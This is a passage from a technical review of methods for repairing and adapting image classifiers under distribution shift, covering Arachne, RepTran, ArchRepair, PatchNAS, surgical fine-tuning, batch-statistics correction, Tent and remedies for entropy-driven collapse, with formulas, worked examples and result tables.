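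Siedel and colleagues took styles from 1,000 paintings. Combining these styles with generated images and TrivialAugment brought accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 93.54%, without any collected failures. They also found that the altered images do not have to look realistic. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of realism, compares the average features of two sets of images and the correlations between those features. It is lower when the sets are more alike. On CIFAR-100, repainting half of the generated images raised this distance from 3.3 to 13.1 but also gave the best accuracy on corrupted images. Accuracy on clean images was highest when they repainted 40%.

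Paintings are therefore an easy baseline for any method that takes its styles from failures. A direct test would be to retrain the same network twice, once with failures as the style images and once with paintings, keeping everything else unchanged. The difference in results would show how much the network learns from the particular failures that the developers collected, beyond what it would learn from any set of unusual textures.

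## Changing one part of a network: Arachne, ArchRepair and surgical fine-tuning

FSGMix and DeepRepair retrain a whole network, which can disturb behaviour that was already correct. If only some of the weights cause a failure, changing just those should do less damage. Programmers repair ordinary software this way, first looking for the faulty lines (fault localisation) and then rewriting them. But no one writes a network's weights by hand, so it is not obvious that a failure can be traced to particular ones. Software engineers have mostly tried to locate failures by scoring weights or layers on how likely they are to be at fault. Machine-learning researchers have instead fine-tuned different parts of a network and compared the results.

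### How Arachne selects weights

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, presented Arachne, which changes a few weights and leaves the rest alone. It considers only the weights that lead into the output layer, and rates each one by two quantities. If oᵢ is the output of unit i, wᵢⱼ the weight from that unit to label j, and L the loss on a failing input, they are

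$$\text{forward impact} = o_i\,w_{ij}, \qquad \text{gradient loss} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}}$$

Forward impact is how much the weight contributes to the label's score. Gradient loss is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. For cross-entropy loss, it equals oᵢ(pⱼ − tⱼ), where pⱼ is the probability the network gives to label j, and tⱼ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others.

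In an invented example, a network gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.7 for "dog", 0.2 for "cat" and 0.05 for "ship". The table shows ratings for four weights, ignoring minus signs.

| Weight | Unit's output | Value of the weight | Gradient loss | Forward impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 to "dog" | 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Unit 1 to "cat" | 2 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Unit 2 to "ship" | 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
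| Unit 3 to "dog" | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The weight from unit 3 scores lower than the first weight on both measures, so Arachne drops it. No weight beats any of the other three on both measures. These three form a set called a Pareto front, and Arachne changes them. In practice, it first shortlists the weights with the highest gradient loss, 20 for each failing input. With five failing inputs, about five weights usually remained in the Pareto front.

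### The search for new values

Arachne looks for new values with particle swarm optimisation. Each of 100 "particles" is a list x of candidate values for the selected weights. In every round, a particle moves partly towards the best list it has found so far (p) and partly towards the best list that any particle has found (g):

$$v \leftarrow \chi\big(v + r_1(p-x) + r_2(g-x)\big), \qquad x \leftarrow x + v$$

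Here v is the particle's velocity, r₁ and r₂ are random numbers, and χ is a constant that slows the swarm down. The fitness function decides which list is best. It uses the failing inputs and 200 inputs that the network classified correctly:

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{N_{\text{patched}}+1}{\text{Loss}_{\text{failing}}+1} + \frac{N_{\text{intact}}+1}{\text{Loss}_{\text{correct}}+1}$$

N_patched counts the failures that the new weights correct, and N_intact counts the correct inputs that stay correct. This formula makes the search conservative. Suppose the losses are averages. If a change corrects the only failing input and lowers its loss from 2 to 0.5, the first term rises by 1. If the same change raises the average loss on the 200 correct inputs from 0.10 to 0.11, the second term falls by about 1.6, and the search rejects the change even though all 200 are still correct.

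Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne on networks they had deliberately under-trained to leave plenty of errors to repair. Given a single failing input, Arachne found a repair in 20% of runs on pictures of clothing, 63% on traffic signs and 37% on CIFAR-10. The search never succeeded when the weights to change were picked at random from the same layer. Picking weights by gradient loss alone fixed the traffic-sign error in 33% of runs and the CIFAR-10 error in 23%, so both of Arachne's selection measures help.

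In another test, Arachne received five examples of the most common CIFAR-10 error, cats labelled as dogs. The repair removed 27.5% of these errors in the training data and 21.3% in the test data, but the network then misclassified more dogs. The repair moved the border between the two labels, which may be useful if one of the errors is more dangerous than the other. Sohn and colleagues recommend Arachne for that purpose, as a temporary patch until someone can retrain the network.

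For birds labelled as deer, ordinary retraining on the same inputs corrected 75% of the failures in the repair set, compared with 44% for Arachne. But only 20% of the retraining runs corrected a failure without causing an error on any of the 200 inputs the network had classified correctly, compared with 80% of Arachne's runs. The later journal version, *Arachne search based repair of deep neural networks*, uses a different search algorithm, differential evolution, and reports that its patches corrected 61.3% of similar errors outside the repair set.

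### RepTran and the cost of a high repair rate

RepTran, by Ishimoto and colleagues, adapts this approach to vision transformers. It changes weights in the feed-forward part of the last transformer block, which has two layers of weights with a layer of hidden units between them. Each hidden unit gets a high score if it is strongly active on failing inputs and its activity varies by a different amount on failing and correct inputs. RepTran then multiplies each weight's forward impact and gradient loss by the score of the hidden unit it connects to, and selects the weights with the highest combined result.

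The tests used 18 sets of misclassifications from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, such as all the images of one class that the network got wrong. On average, Arachne corrected 17.1% of the same kind of error in new test images, and RepTran corrected 74.7%. These were errors on ordinary images from the training distribution, so the tests didn't measure how well either method repairs errors caused by fog or a new scanner.

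Most of the difference came from the number of weights changed. RepTran changed 472, while Arachne's Pareto front contained only 11 on average. Ishimoto and colleagues built a version of Arachne that can select any number of weights. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by combining the repair rate with the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct. With 472 weights each, RepTran scored 0.914 on CIFAR-100 and the modified Arachne 0.908, compared with 0.141 for randomly chosen weights. The choice of weights clearly matters, but Arachne's older selection measures work almost as well as RepTran's.

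RepTran's repairs also made the network misclassify 1.5% of the images it had previously classified correctly, against 0.2% for Arachne. That 1.5% is a share of around 9,000 test images, whereas the 74.7% is a share of only the 8 to 42 test errors in each target set. On average, RepTran corrected about 15 targeted errors and introduced about 134 new ones, while Arachne corrected about 3 and introduced about 13. In the worst case, RepTran corrected 12 and introduced nearly 500. The repairs may also have corrected errors outside the target set, which these counts exclude, so the overall loss of accuracy may have been smaller. Such repairs are worthwhile only if the targeted errors are much more serious than the new ones.

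### How ArchRepair finds and rebuilds a block

A handful of weights may be too few to correct a fault that spans several layers. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ArchRepair*, therefore repair a whole block, a group of consecutive layers that the designer of a network treats as a unit. The first step borrows a formula from software testing that rates a line of code by how often it runs in failed and successful tests. If unit j is on for a share mⱼ of the misclassified images and a share cⱼ of the correctly classified ones, its suspiciousness is

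$$s_j = \frac{m_j}{m_j + c_j}$$

A unit that is on for 80% of the misclassified images and 20% of the others scores 0.8, and one that is on equally often for both scores 0.5. ArchRepair then multiplies each score by a factor that grows with the distance between the unit's gradient on the failures and the average gradient. It ranks all the units and picks the block with the most high-ranking units.

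The gradient factor can change which block the scores identify as the best to repair. In a ResNet-18, the plain scores pointed to the first block and the adjusted scores to the fourth. Qi and colleagues repaired each of the four main blocks in turn to check. On CIFAR-10, repairing the fourth block gave the highest accuracy, 88.3%, compared with 85.4% for the first. The adjusted scores also identified the best block in three further tests. Two of these used a ResNet-50, where the third block was best. All the tests measured accuracy on clean images.

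The second step changes the structure of the chosen block as well as its weights. ArchRepair represents the block as a series of nodes, each of which holds an intermediate result and can receive input from every earlier node. A connection between two nodes can be one of six operations: no connection, a direct copy, two kinds of pooling (which summarise neighbouring values) or two kinds of convolution (which apply a small filter across the image). Trying every combination would take far too long, so the method starts with a blend of all six:

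$$e(X) = \sum_{o} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\; o(X)$$

The numbers α control the share of each operation o in the blend. They can vary continuously, so gradient descent can adjust them as it adjusts weights. ArchRepair alternates between training the block's weights on one set of images and the α values on another. It then keeps only the operation with the largest share on each connection and fine-tunes the weights of the resulting network.

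### Neuron, layer, block or whole network

Qi and colleagues justify working on blocks with a preliminary experiment that changed the network's weights but not its structure. They used 100 failures to choose the neuron, layer or block with the largest gradient, then trained only that part on the ordinary training set. The table gives the change in accuracy on clean test images, in percentage points. The 2023 journal version of *ArchRepair* reports the same results as averages of five runs.

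| Network and dataset | Neuron | Layer | Block | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.37 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 2.12 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-101, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

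Block repair never beat layer repair by more than 0.07 percentage points, or seven images in a test set of 10,000. That is too little to support the claim that blocks are the best level for repair. Changing the whole network gave the largest gain in five of the six cases, though it took about twice as long as block repair on the smallest network.

The full ArchRepair method did much better. Qi and colleagues report average gains of 3.9 points on clean data and 7.8 on corrupted data. The clean-data figure matches the average for the four networks they tested on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, the average gain on clean images was only about 0.6 points, and one of the four networks lost 1.9.

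Some of the gain on CIFAR-10 may come from further training. The original networks classified only 85% to 88% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas standard training reached about 95% in the AugMix experiments, which used other designs. The full method also trained on 1,000 failures as well as the original data, so comparing it with the preliminary experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the new structure. The best evidence for rebuilding blocks is the comparison with a version of ArchRepair that rebuilds a single layer. On ResNet-18, the single-layer version raised accuracy by 0.02 points, compared with 3.3 for the block version.

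Qi and colleagues repaired a ResNet-18 separately for each of 15 types of image corruption. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 69.2% to 77.8% with ArchRepair and to 76.9% with Arachne. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, ArchRepair raised it only from 13.7% to 14.9%. Searching for a new structure therefore gained about one point over Arachne on CIFAR-10-C. The results don't show whether the repair had to be in the block that ArchRepair chose.

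### Adding a module and keeping the old weights

Another way to protect existing behaviour is to leave every original weight unchanged. *PatchNAS* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds a small patch network that corrects the original network's intermediate results. This also lets a company send the same large network to every device and update only the patch for local conditions.

PatchNAS must decide for each image whether to use the patch, and where. It divides the original network into stages and attaches a probe to each, a small classifier that predicts the label from the stage's output. For an image with a known label, it then estimates the Fisher information of each stage. This is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct label, taken over the stage's weights θ:

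$$F_i(x) = \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{\theta \in S_i}\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta}\right)^2$$

Here |Sᵢ| is the number of weights in stage i. A high value means small changes to the stage would strongly affect the probability of the correct answer. PatchNAS treats the stage with the highest value as the faulty one.

New images have no labels, so a component called the patch gate learns to predict these values from the output of each stage. If the predicted values add up to more than a threshold, the patch intervenes at the stage with the highest value. The method therefore locates faults separately for each image, and two foggy photographs may need correction at different stages.

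PatchNAS also searches for the patch's structure, but its search needs no labels. It trains many candidate structures together on tasks such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, then picks the best of 200 sampled structures. It then trains the chosen patch on a small number of failures and normal images. Fang and colleagues report better results than earlier repair methods on four networks and 15 types of noise, with fewer resources needed for deployment.

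*DeepPatch* is a simpler design for teams that no longer have the original training data. An arbiter sends clean images to the original network and corrupted ones to a new one. Both methods can keep drawdown low only if the switch is accurate. Suppose the original network classifies 95% of clean images correctly and the patched route only 80%. If the switch wrongly diverts 5% of clean images, and these are no harder than the rest, accuracy on clean images is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 80%, or about 94.3%. If it diverts half of them, accuracy falls to 87.5%. Neither method repairs a corruption that the switch does not recognise.

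### Surgical fine-tuning

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, studied which part of a network to change under real and simulated shifts. They fine-tuned one block of a trained network on a small labelled sample of shifted data, froze everything else, and repeated this for each block. People usually fine-tune either all the weights or only the last layers, assuming that the early layers detect edges and textures that are useful everywhere.

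The shifts fell into three types. Input-level shifts change the pixels, as noise or blur does. Feature-level shifts change which varieties of a class appear, so that a network trained on some kinds of vegetable must recognise others. Output-level shifts change how features relate to labels. For example, CIFAR-Flip, a concept shift, reverses the numbering of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so that class 0 becomes 9 and class 1 becomes 8. Two other datasets contain natural shifts. Camelyon17 has medical images from different hospitals, and FMoW has satellite images from different regions and years. The table gives accuracy on new shifted images, in percent.

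| Shift | No fine-tuning | All weights | Best single part | Where it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | First block |
| ImageNet-C | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | First block |
| Living-17, new kinds of animal | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | Middle block |
| Entity-30, new kinds of object | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | Middle block |
| CIFAR-Flip | 0.0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | Last layer |
| Camelyon17 | 86.2 | 92.3 | 95.6 | First layer |
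| FMoW | 35.5 | 38.9 | 44.9 | Last three blocks |

In every case, tuning the right part of the network worked better than tuning all of it. The natural shifts also roughly fit the pattern, since hospitals differ in lighting and staining, while regions differ in the shape and spacing of their buildings. But that explanation was given after the results were known, and the gaps on these two datasets were smaller with a different training algorithm.

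Labelled data from the new distribution mattered much more than the choice of block. On CIFAR-10-C, fine-tuning all the weights with 1,000 corrupted images raised accuracy by 27.3 points, and tuning only the first block added another 2.9. The advantage of tuning only the first block shrank as the number of labelled images grew.

The choice of which weights to change mattered more without labels. Lee and colleagues tested a method that updates a network to make its predictions more confident across altered copies of each incoming image. When the updates accumulated from image to image, changing all the weights reduced accuracy on ImageNet-C from 46.5% to 1.8%, while changing only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

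### Why early layers suit corrupted inputs

The intuition for changing only part of a network comes from how images are produced. Objects with a given label have certain features, and a camera turns those features into pixels. A classifier reverses these steps, going from pixels to features to a label. If a shift changes only one step, such as the camera step, only the part of the network that reverses it should need to change.

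Lee and colleagues prove a simple version of this for a network with two layers, where B holds the weights of the first layer and v those of the second:

$$f(x) = v^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Bx)$$

Suppose a corruption replaces every input x with Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. Changes in brightness and some kinds of blur have this form. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the corruption exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Changing v may not be enough, because the first layer may have discarded information that v needs. For example, let f(x) = 2 ReLU(3x), so that an input of 4 gives 24. If a corruption reverses the sign of the input, the hidden unit receives −12 and outputs 0, and no value of v can turn 0 into 24. Changing the first weight from 3 to −3 restores the answer.

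Now suppose the inputs stay the same but every correct output is multiplied by t. Multiplying v by t solves the problem, but changing only the first layer may not. If t = −1, the network in the example would have to output −24, which is impossible because 2 ReLU(·) is never negative.

These proofs show that, for each shift, one layer can always correct it and the other sometimes can't. They don't show that every input corruption needs an early repair, because doubling either weight in the example corrects a corruption that halves the input.

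### Why changing fewer weights can be better

Fine-tuning all the weights can give worse results than fine-tuning one layer, even though it can always make the same change. Lee and colleagues explain why for a two-layer network without ReLU. They assume that the new data contain some input directions absent from the original training data, and that the fine-tuning sample is large enough to cover the new directions but too small to cover all the old ones.

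For example, suppose the network computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃) and the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃. Training produced v = 1 and b₁ = b₂ = 2, but b₃ stayed at 0 because x₃ was always 0 in the original data. The team now fine-tunes the network on one new example with x₁ = x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 and a correct answer of 2.

- If only the first layer can change, b₃ rises to 2 and the network is correct for every input.
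- If both layers can change, gradient descent in very small steps ends with b₃ ≈ 1.25 and v ≈ 1.60. Their product is 2, so the new example is correct. But v also multiplies b₁ and b₂, and the network now gives 3.2 instead of 2 for x₁ = 1.

The last layer has adapted to the new direction and damaged the old ones, but none of the fine-tuning examples show the damage. Provable repair has the same problem. The fine-tuning proof covers a linear network with one hidden unit, so it is only a possible explanation for what happens in real networks.

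### Can a program find the right place?

Trying every block takes one fine-tuning run per block, so Lee and colleagues tested a rule that needs less computation. Auto-RGN divides the size of the gradient for each group of weights by the size of the weights themselves, and gives groups with a larger ratio a higher learning rate. It matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on all seven datasets tested. On CIFAR-10-C its accuracy was 81.4%, and its gain over ordinary fine-tuning was about half that of the best block. Another rule, based on how consistent the gradients were across images, reached only 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip, compared with 85.9% for ordinary fine-tuning.

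To test localisation on a known fault, they added random noise to the weights of one part of a CIFAR-10 network and then tuned each part in turn. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent.

| Part tuned | Noise in block 1 | Noise in block 2 | Noise in block 3 | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Block 2 | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Block 3 | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
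| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| All | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Tuning the damaged block worked best when the damage was in one of the first three blocks. But when the damage was in the last layer, tuning block 3 worked as well as tuning the last layer. A successful repair therefore doesn't prove that the fault was in the part that changed, which is a problem for any method that tests its fault localisation by whether the repair succeeds.

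### Whether the two lines of research agree

Both lines of research found that changing some parts of a network works better than changing others, and both use gradients to find those parts. They favour different parts mostly because they deal with different types of failure. Surgical fine-tuning favours the first block for corrupted images. RepTran changes weights near the output, and ArchRepair did best in the third or fourth block, but RepTran's targets and ArchRepair's block-by-block tests were ordinary errors on clean images. A network that confuses cats with dogs on clear photographs probably detects edges well enough and makes its mistake in later layers. Arachne also changes weights near the output, but it prefers the last layer to save time, so its choice is not evidence about where faults lie.

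Other results fit less well. In the comparison by Qi and colleagues, Arachne raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by 7.6 points, nearly as much as ArchRepair, and PRoViT made large gains on weather-damaged photographs by changing only the last layer of a transformer. Late layers can evidently compensate for some corruptions, at least when the early layers still pass on enough information. A direct test would be to compute ArchRepair's suspiciousness scores on failures caused by fog, repair each block separately, and check whether the first block has the highest score and gives the best results when repaired.

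The two lines of work also have different goals. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy only on the shifted data, so their results do not include drawdown. Their theory suggests it could be large. In the example with the reversed sign, changing the first weight to −3 corrects every reversed input, but the original input of 4 now gives 0. Likewise, a first block adapted to fog may distort clear photographs. A camera used in both conditions would need either one block that handles both or the original and adapted blocks with a switch between them, like the one in DeepPatch.

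## Adapting while the network runs: batch statistics, Tent and input correction

In software engineering, healing gets a failing program working again while it runs, for example by restarting it or changing its input. Repair corrects the fault in the source code. Fine-tuning a network on its failures is closer to repair, because someone has to collect and label the failures, change the network and release it again. A deployed network can also adapt to a shift while it runs, without labels. Test-time adaptation does this by updating the network, while input correction changes the images instead.

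### Stored means and variances

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the values inside the network in a standard range. For a value z in one channel, the layer computes

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns. During training, the layer calculates μ and σ from the current batch of images. After training, it uses fixed values estimated from the whole training set, so that the result for one image does not depend on which others arrive with it.

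A shift can make these stored values wrong. Suppose a channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 over the training images, and its values at three places in a clear photograph are 6, 10 and 14. Fog raises the channel's values and narrows their spread, so the values at those places become 14, 15 and 16, and the mean and standard deviation over all foggy images are 15 and 1. The table shows what the layer outputs if γ is 1 and β is 0.

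| Image | Mean and standard deviation used | Normalised values | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10 and 4 (stored) | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Foggy | 10 and 4 (stored) | 1, 1.25, 1.5 | 1, 1.25, 1.5 |
| Foggy | 15 and 1 (from foggy images) | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Foggy | 14 and 2 (a blend) | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |

With the stored statistics, the unit is on at all three places instead of one. Statistics from the foggy images restore the original pattern exactly, but only because the fog in this example just shifts and compresses the channel.

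A few images give an unreliable estimate of the new statistics. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore blend the stored values (μₛ, σₛ) with those of n new images (μₜ, σₜ):

$$w = \frac{n}{n+N}, \qquad \bar\mu = (1-w)\,\mu_s + w\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\sigma_t^2$$

Here w is the weight of the new images, and the constant N sets how many images the stored values count for. The last row of the table uses N = 16 and 64 foggy images, so w is 0.8. The mean is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 15 = 14, and the variance is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.

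### Where new statistics help

Re-estimating the statistics raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7% and lowered its mean corruption error from 76.7 to 62.2. This required no labels and left the learned weights unchanged. Batches of eight images were enough to reach 48.6% accuracy, and blending a single image's statistics with the stored values lowered the mean corruption error to 71.4. All 25 network designs that Schneider and colleagues tested improved.

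The method also adds to the benefit of augmentation. A network trained with AugMix improved from 48.3% to 59.8%, almost as large a gain as the ordinary network's. But training on far more data seems to make the correction unnecessary. A ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images scored 51.7 before the correction and 51.6 after, and a larger version got slightly worse.

For the correction to work, all the images in a batch must share the same shift. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions together, the error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because one mean cannot suit both dark and bright pictures. The correction did not improve accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and the error on the natural adversarial photographs of ImageNet-A stayed above 99%. But it lowered the error on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes from 63.8%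 to 59.9%. These results suggest that new statistics help when the features a network relies on are still in the image but at the wrong level or scale, and not when an object looks like something else, such as a fox squirrel that resembles a sea lion.

### Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go a step further and also adjust γ and β. Without labels, they cannot use the cross-entropy loss, so they minimise the entropy of the network's own output:

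$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where pₖ is the probability of label k. Entropy is low when the network is confident. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two labels give 0.33, and 0.5 for each gives 0.69. Wang and colleagues chose this loss because confident predictions were more often correct on corrupted images, and because stronger corruption raised both the entropy and the error.

For each batch, Tent does the following:

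1. It calculates μ and σ from the batch in every normalisation layer and classifies the images.
2. It calculates how the average entropy would change with each γ and β.
3. It moves γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy. The new values apply from the next batch onwards.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Updating only these matters, because updating all the weights never beat the unadapted network. This fits the result by Lee and colleagues in which accumulated unlabelled updates ruined a network whose weights could all change. However, *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that adjusting only the normalisation parameters works best for convolutional networks, while adjusting all parameters works best for vision transformers.

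The table gives error rates in percent. The CIFAR columns use only the highest severity, and the unadapted ImageNet-C figure comes from the ResNet-50 of Schneider and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8 | 67.2 | 60.8 |
| New statistics only | 17.3 | 42.6 | 49.9 |
| Tent | 14.3 | 37.3 | 44.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the new statistics, especially on CIFAR-10-C, and Tent adds 3 to 6 points. Tent also helped a network trained on scenes from a driving game to label real streets. The overlap between its labels and the correct regions rose from 28.8% to 35.8% with Tent, and to 31.4% with new statistics alone.

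But Tent can also increase error. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and Tent raised this to 79.8%. Tent brought no improvement on ImageNetV2 or a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set. Wang and colleagues point out that error is higher on both sets than on the originals, so there is a shift, though adaptation can't correct it.

### Collapse over millions of images

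These experiments adapted a fresh copy of the network to each corruption. A network in a working camera would meet one condition after another, and its updates would accumulate. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for this, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each run contains 7.5 million images with two corruptions at a time, one fading out as the other grows stronger. The benchmark sets the severities to keep an unadapted ResNet-50 at a steady accuracy of about 34%, 17% or 2%, so a fall in an adapted network's accuracy cannot come from harder images.

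The table gives average accuracy in percent. The first column covers an older, shorter test that joins the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at full severity.

| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
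| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Tent ends up far worse than no adaptation. Recomputing the statistics alone never causes collapse here, because they are computed afresh for each batch and errors cannot build up. ETA refines Tent by ignoring images whose predictions are uncertain or resemble earlier ones. It does very well on the short test but fails on the longer one. CoTTA and EATA have safeguards against collapse. CoTTA restores 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step, but still collapses. EATA adds to ETA a penalty for moving away from the original weights. It avoids collapse with a ResNet-50, but with a vision transformer on CCC-Medium it scores 38.5%, below the unadapted network's 42.0%.

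RDumb is ETA with a reset to the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. It scored 50.2% with the same transformer. Resets work because ETA adapts quickly and deteriorates slowly. ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, so the network spends little of each cycle relearning. The exact interval is not critical, since accuracy on held-out corruptions was 46.7% with resets every 1,000 steps, 46.4% with 2,000 and 44.4% with 250.

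With a Swin transformer on CCC-Hard, RDumb did worse than no adaptation, scoring 8.0% against 9.3%. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that no single reset interval is likely to suit every case. A vehicle that resets in the middle of a snowstorm would briefly be as unreliable as if it had never adapted. The paper also finds that performance deteriorates over long runs on artistic renditions and on DomainNet, which contains images in several styles, so the problem is not limited to synthetic corruptions.

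### How minimising entropy reinforces errors

The gradient of the entropy shows the basic danger. If sₖ is the network's score for label k before it converts scores into probabilities, then

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial s_k} = -p_k\,(\log p_k + H)$$

Suppose the network gives a foggy photograph of a bridge probabilities of 0.6 for "geyser", 0.3 for "bridge" and 0.1 for "ship". The entropy is 0.90, and its gradients with respect to the three scores are −0.23, 0.09 and 0.14. Gradient descent therefore raises the score for "geyser" and lowers the other two, because the formula does not include the correct label. The update changes a γ and β that every image shares, so it also moves other foggy photographs towards "geyser".

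If this were all that happened, Tent would need mostly correct predictions to start from. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Entropy Enigma* by adapting the network only on images it had initially misclassified. This excluded 45% of the set, the images the network was most confident about. Accuracy on other images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when nothing was excluded. It rose by 7.9 points even without any image whose correct label was among the network's top ten guesses.

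Their explanation is that minimising entropy pulls similar images together inside the network. At first, the resulting clusters stay close to where training images of the same class lie, and outlying images join the correct cluster. After many steps, the clusters keep tightening but drift away from the training images, and accuracy falls. Across several corruption benchmarks, accuracy fell more when the clusters drifted further in this later phase (a correlation of −0.79).

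Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* that a strong shift can push images of different classes into one cluster before any adaptation takes place. Because Tent leaves the final classifier unchanged, it tightens the merged cluster on one side of a fixed decision boundary and cannot separate the classes. The table gives the percentage of images that belong to one class and the percentage that the network assigns to it. The tissue images come from Camelyon17, and the network was trained on those from hospital 2.

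| Shift | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| To hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Heavy fog, ImageNet-C | Geyser | 0.2 | 25.5 | 99.3 |

Adaptation nearly removed the mild bias at hospital 4, but at hospital 5 the adapted network classified every sample as normal, including all the tumours. A developer who had seen only the result at hospital 4 would have had no reason to expect this failure.

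When a network confidently gives the same answer for every image, its predictions have almost no entropy, so the loss does not reveal the failure. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) reports that when the images in a batch were too alike, the model collapsed at two of three learning rates, which only labels would have revealed. Batches from a real camera are often like this, since consecutive frames tend to show the same objects. *REALM* (2023) lists single-image batches, noisy images, high learning rates and mixed shifts as further causes of collapse to one class.

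### Proposed remedies

Nielen and colleagues reduce the influence of labels that the network predicts too often. They divide each image's entropy by K times the share of images predicted to have the same label, where K is the number of labels. At hospital 5, with two labels, an image predicted as normal gets a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85) ≈ 0.59, and one predicted as a tumour gets 1/(2 × 0.15) ≈ 3.33. Both groups then contribute equally to the update. For datasets with many labels, they estimate the shares with a running average over earlier batches.

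Nielen and colleagues report that this prevents collapse on four medical datasets and ImageNet-C, and matches or beats other methods. This supports their explanation of the collapse, since the change targets only the bias. But the weights depend only on the share of samples predicted to be in each class. In a screening programme where 85% of samples really are normal, the method would give the same large weights to the few suspected tumours, although nothing needed correcting.

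Several other methods choose which images to learn from. EATA skips uncertain ones, because its inventors found that adapting on them can hurt performance, according to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024). The experiment with the removed images raises some doubt about this rule, because the network improved when its most confident predictions were left out. SAR instead looks for parameters around which the entropy changes little, so that one misleading batch does less harm, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023). *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* proposes correcting the network's outputs one batch at a time without changing its parameters, so errors cannot build up.

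Vision-language models classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the labels, so changing those descriptions is another way to adapt them. Test-time prompt tuning keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the numbers that represent the description until the average prediction over several crops of one image becomes more confident. It can start again from the original description for each image, so errors need not accumulate. However, the loss is still entropy, which is as low for a confident wrong answer as for an equally confident right one.

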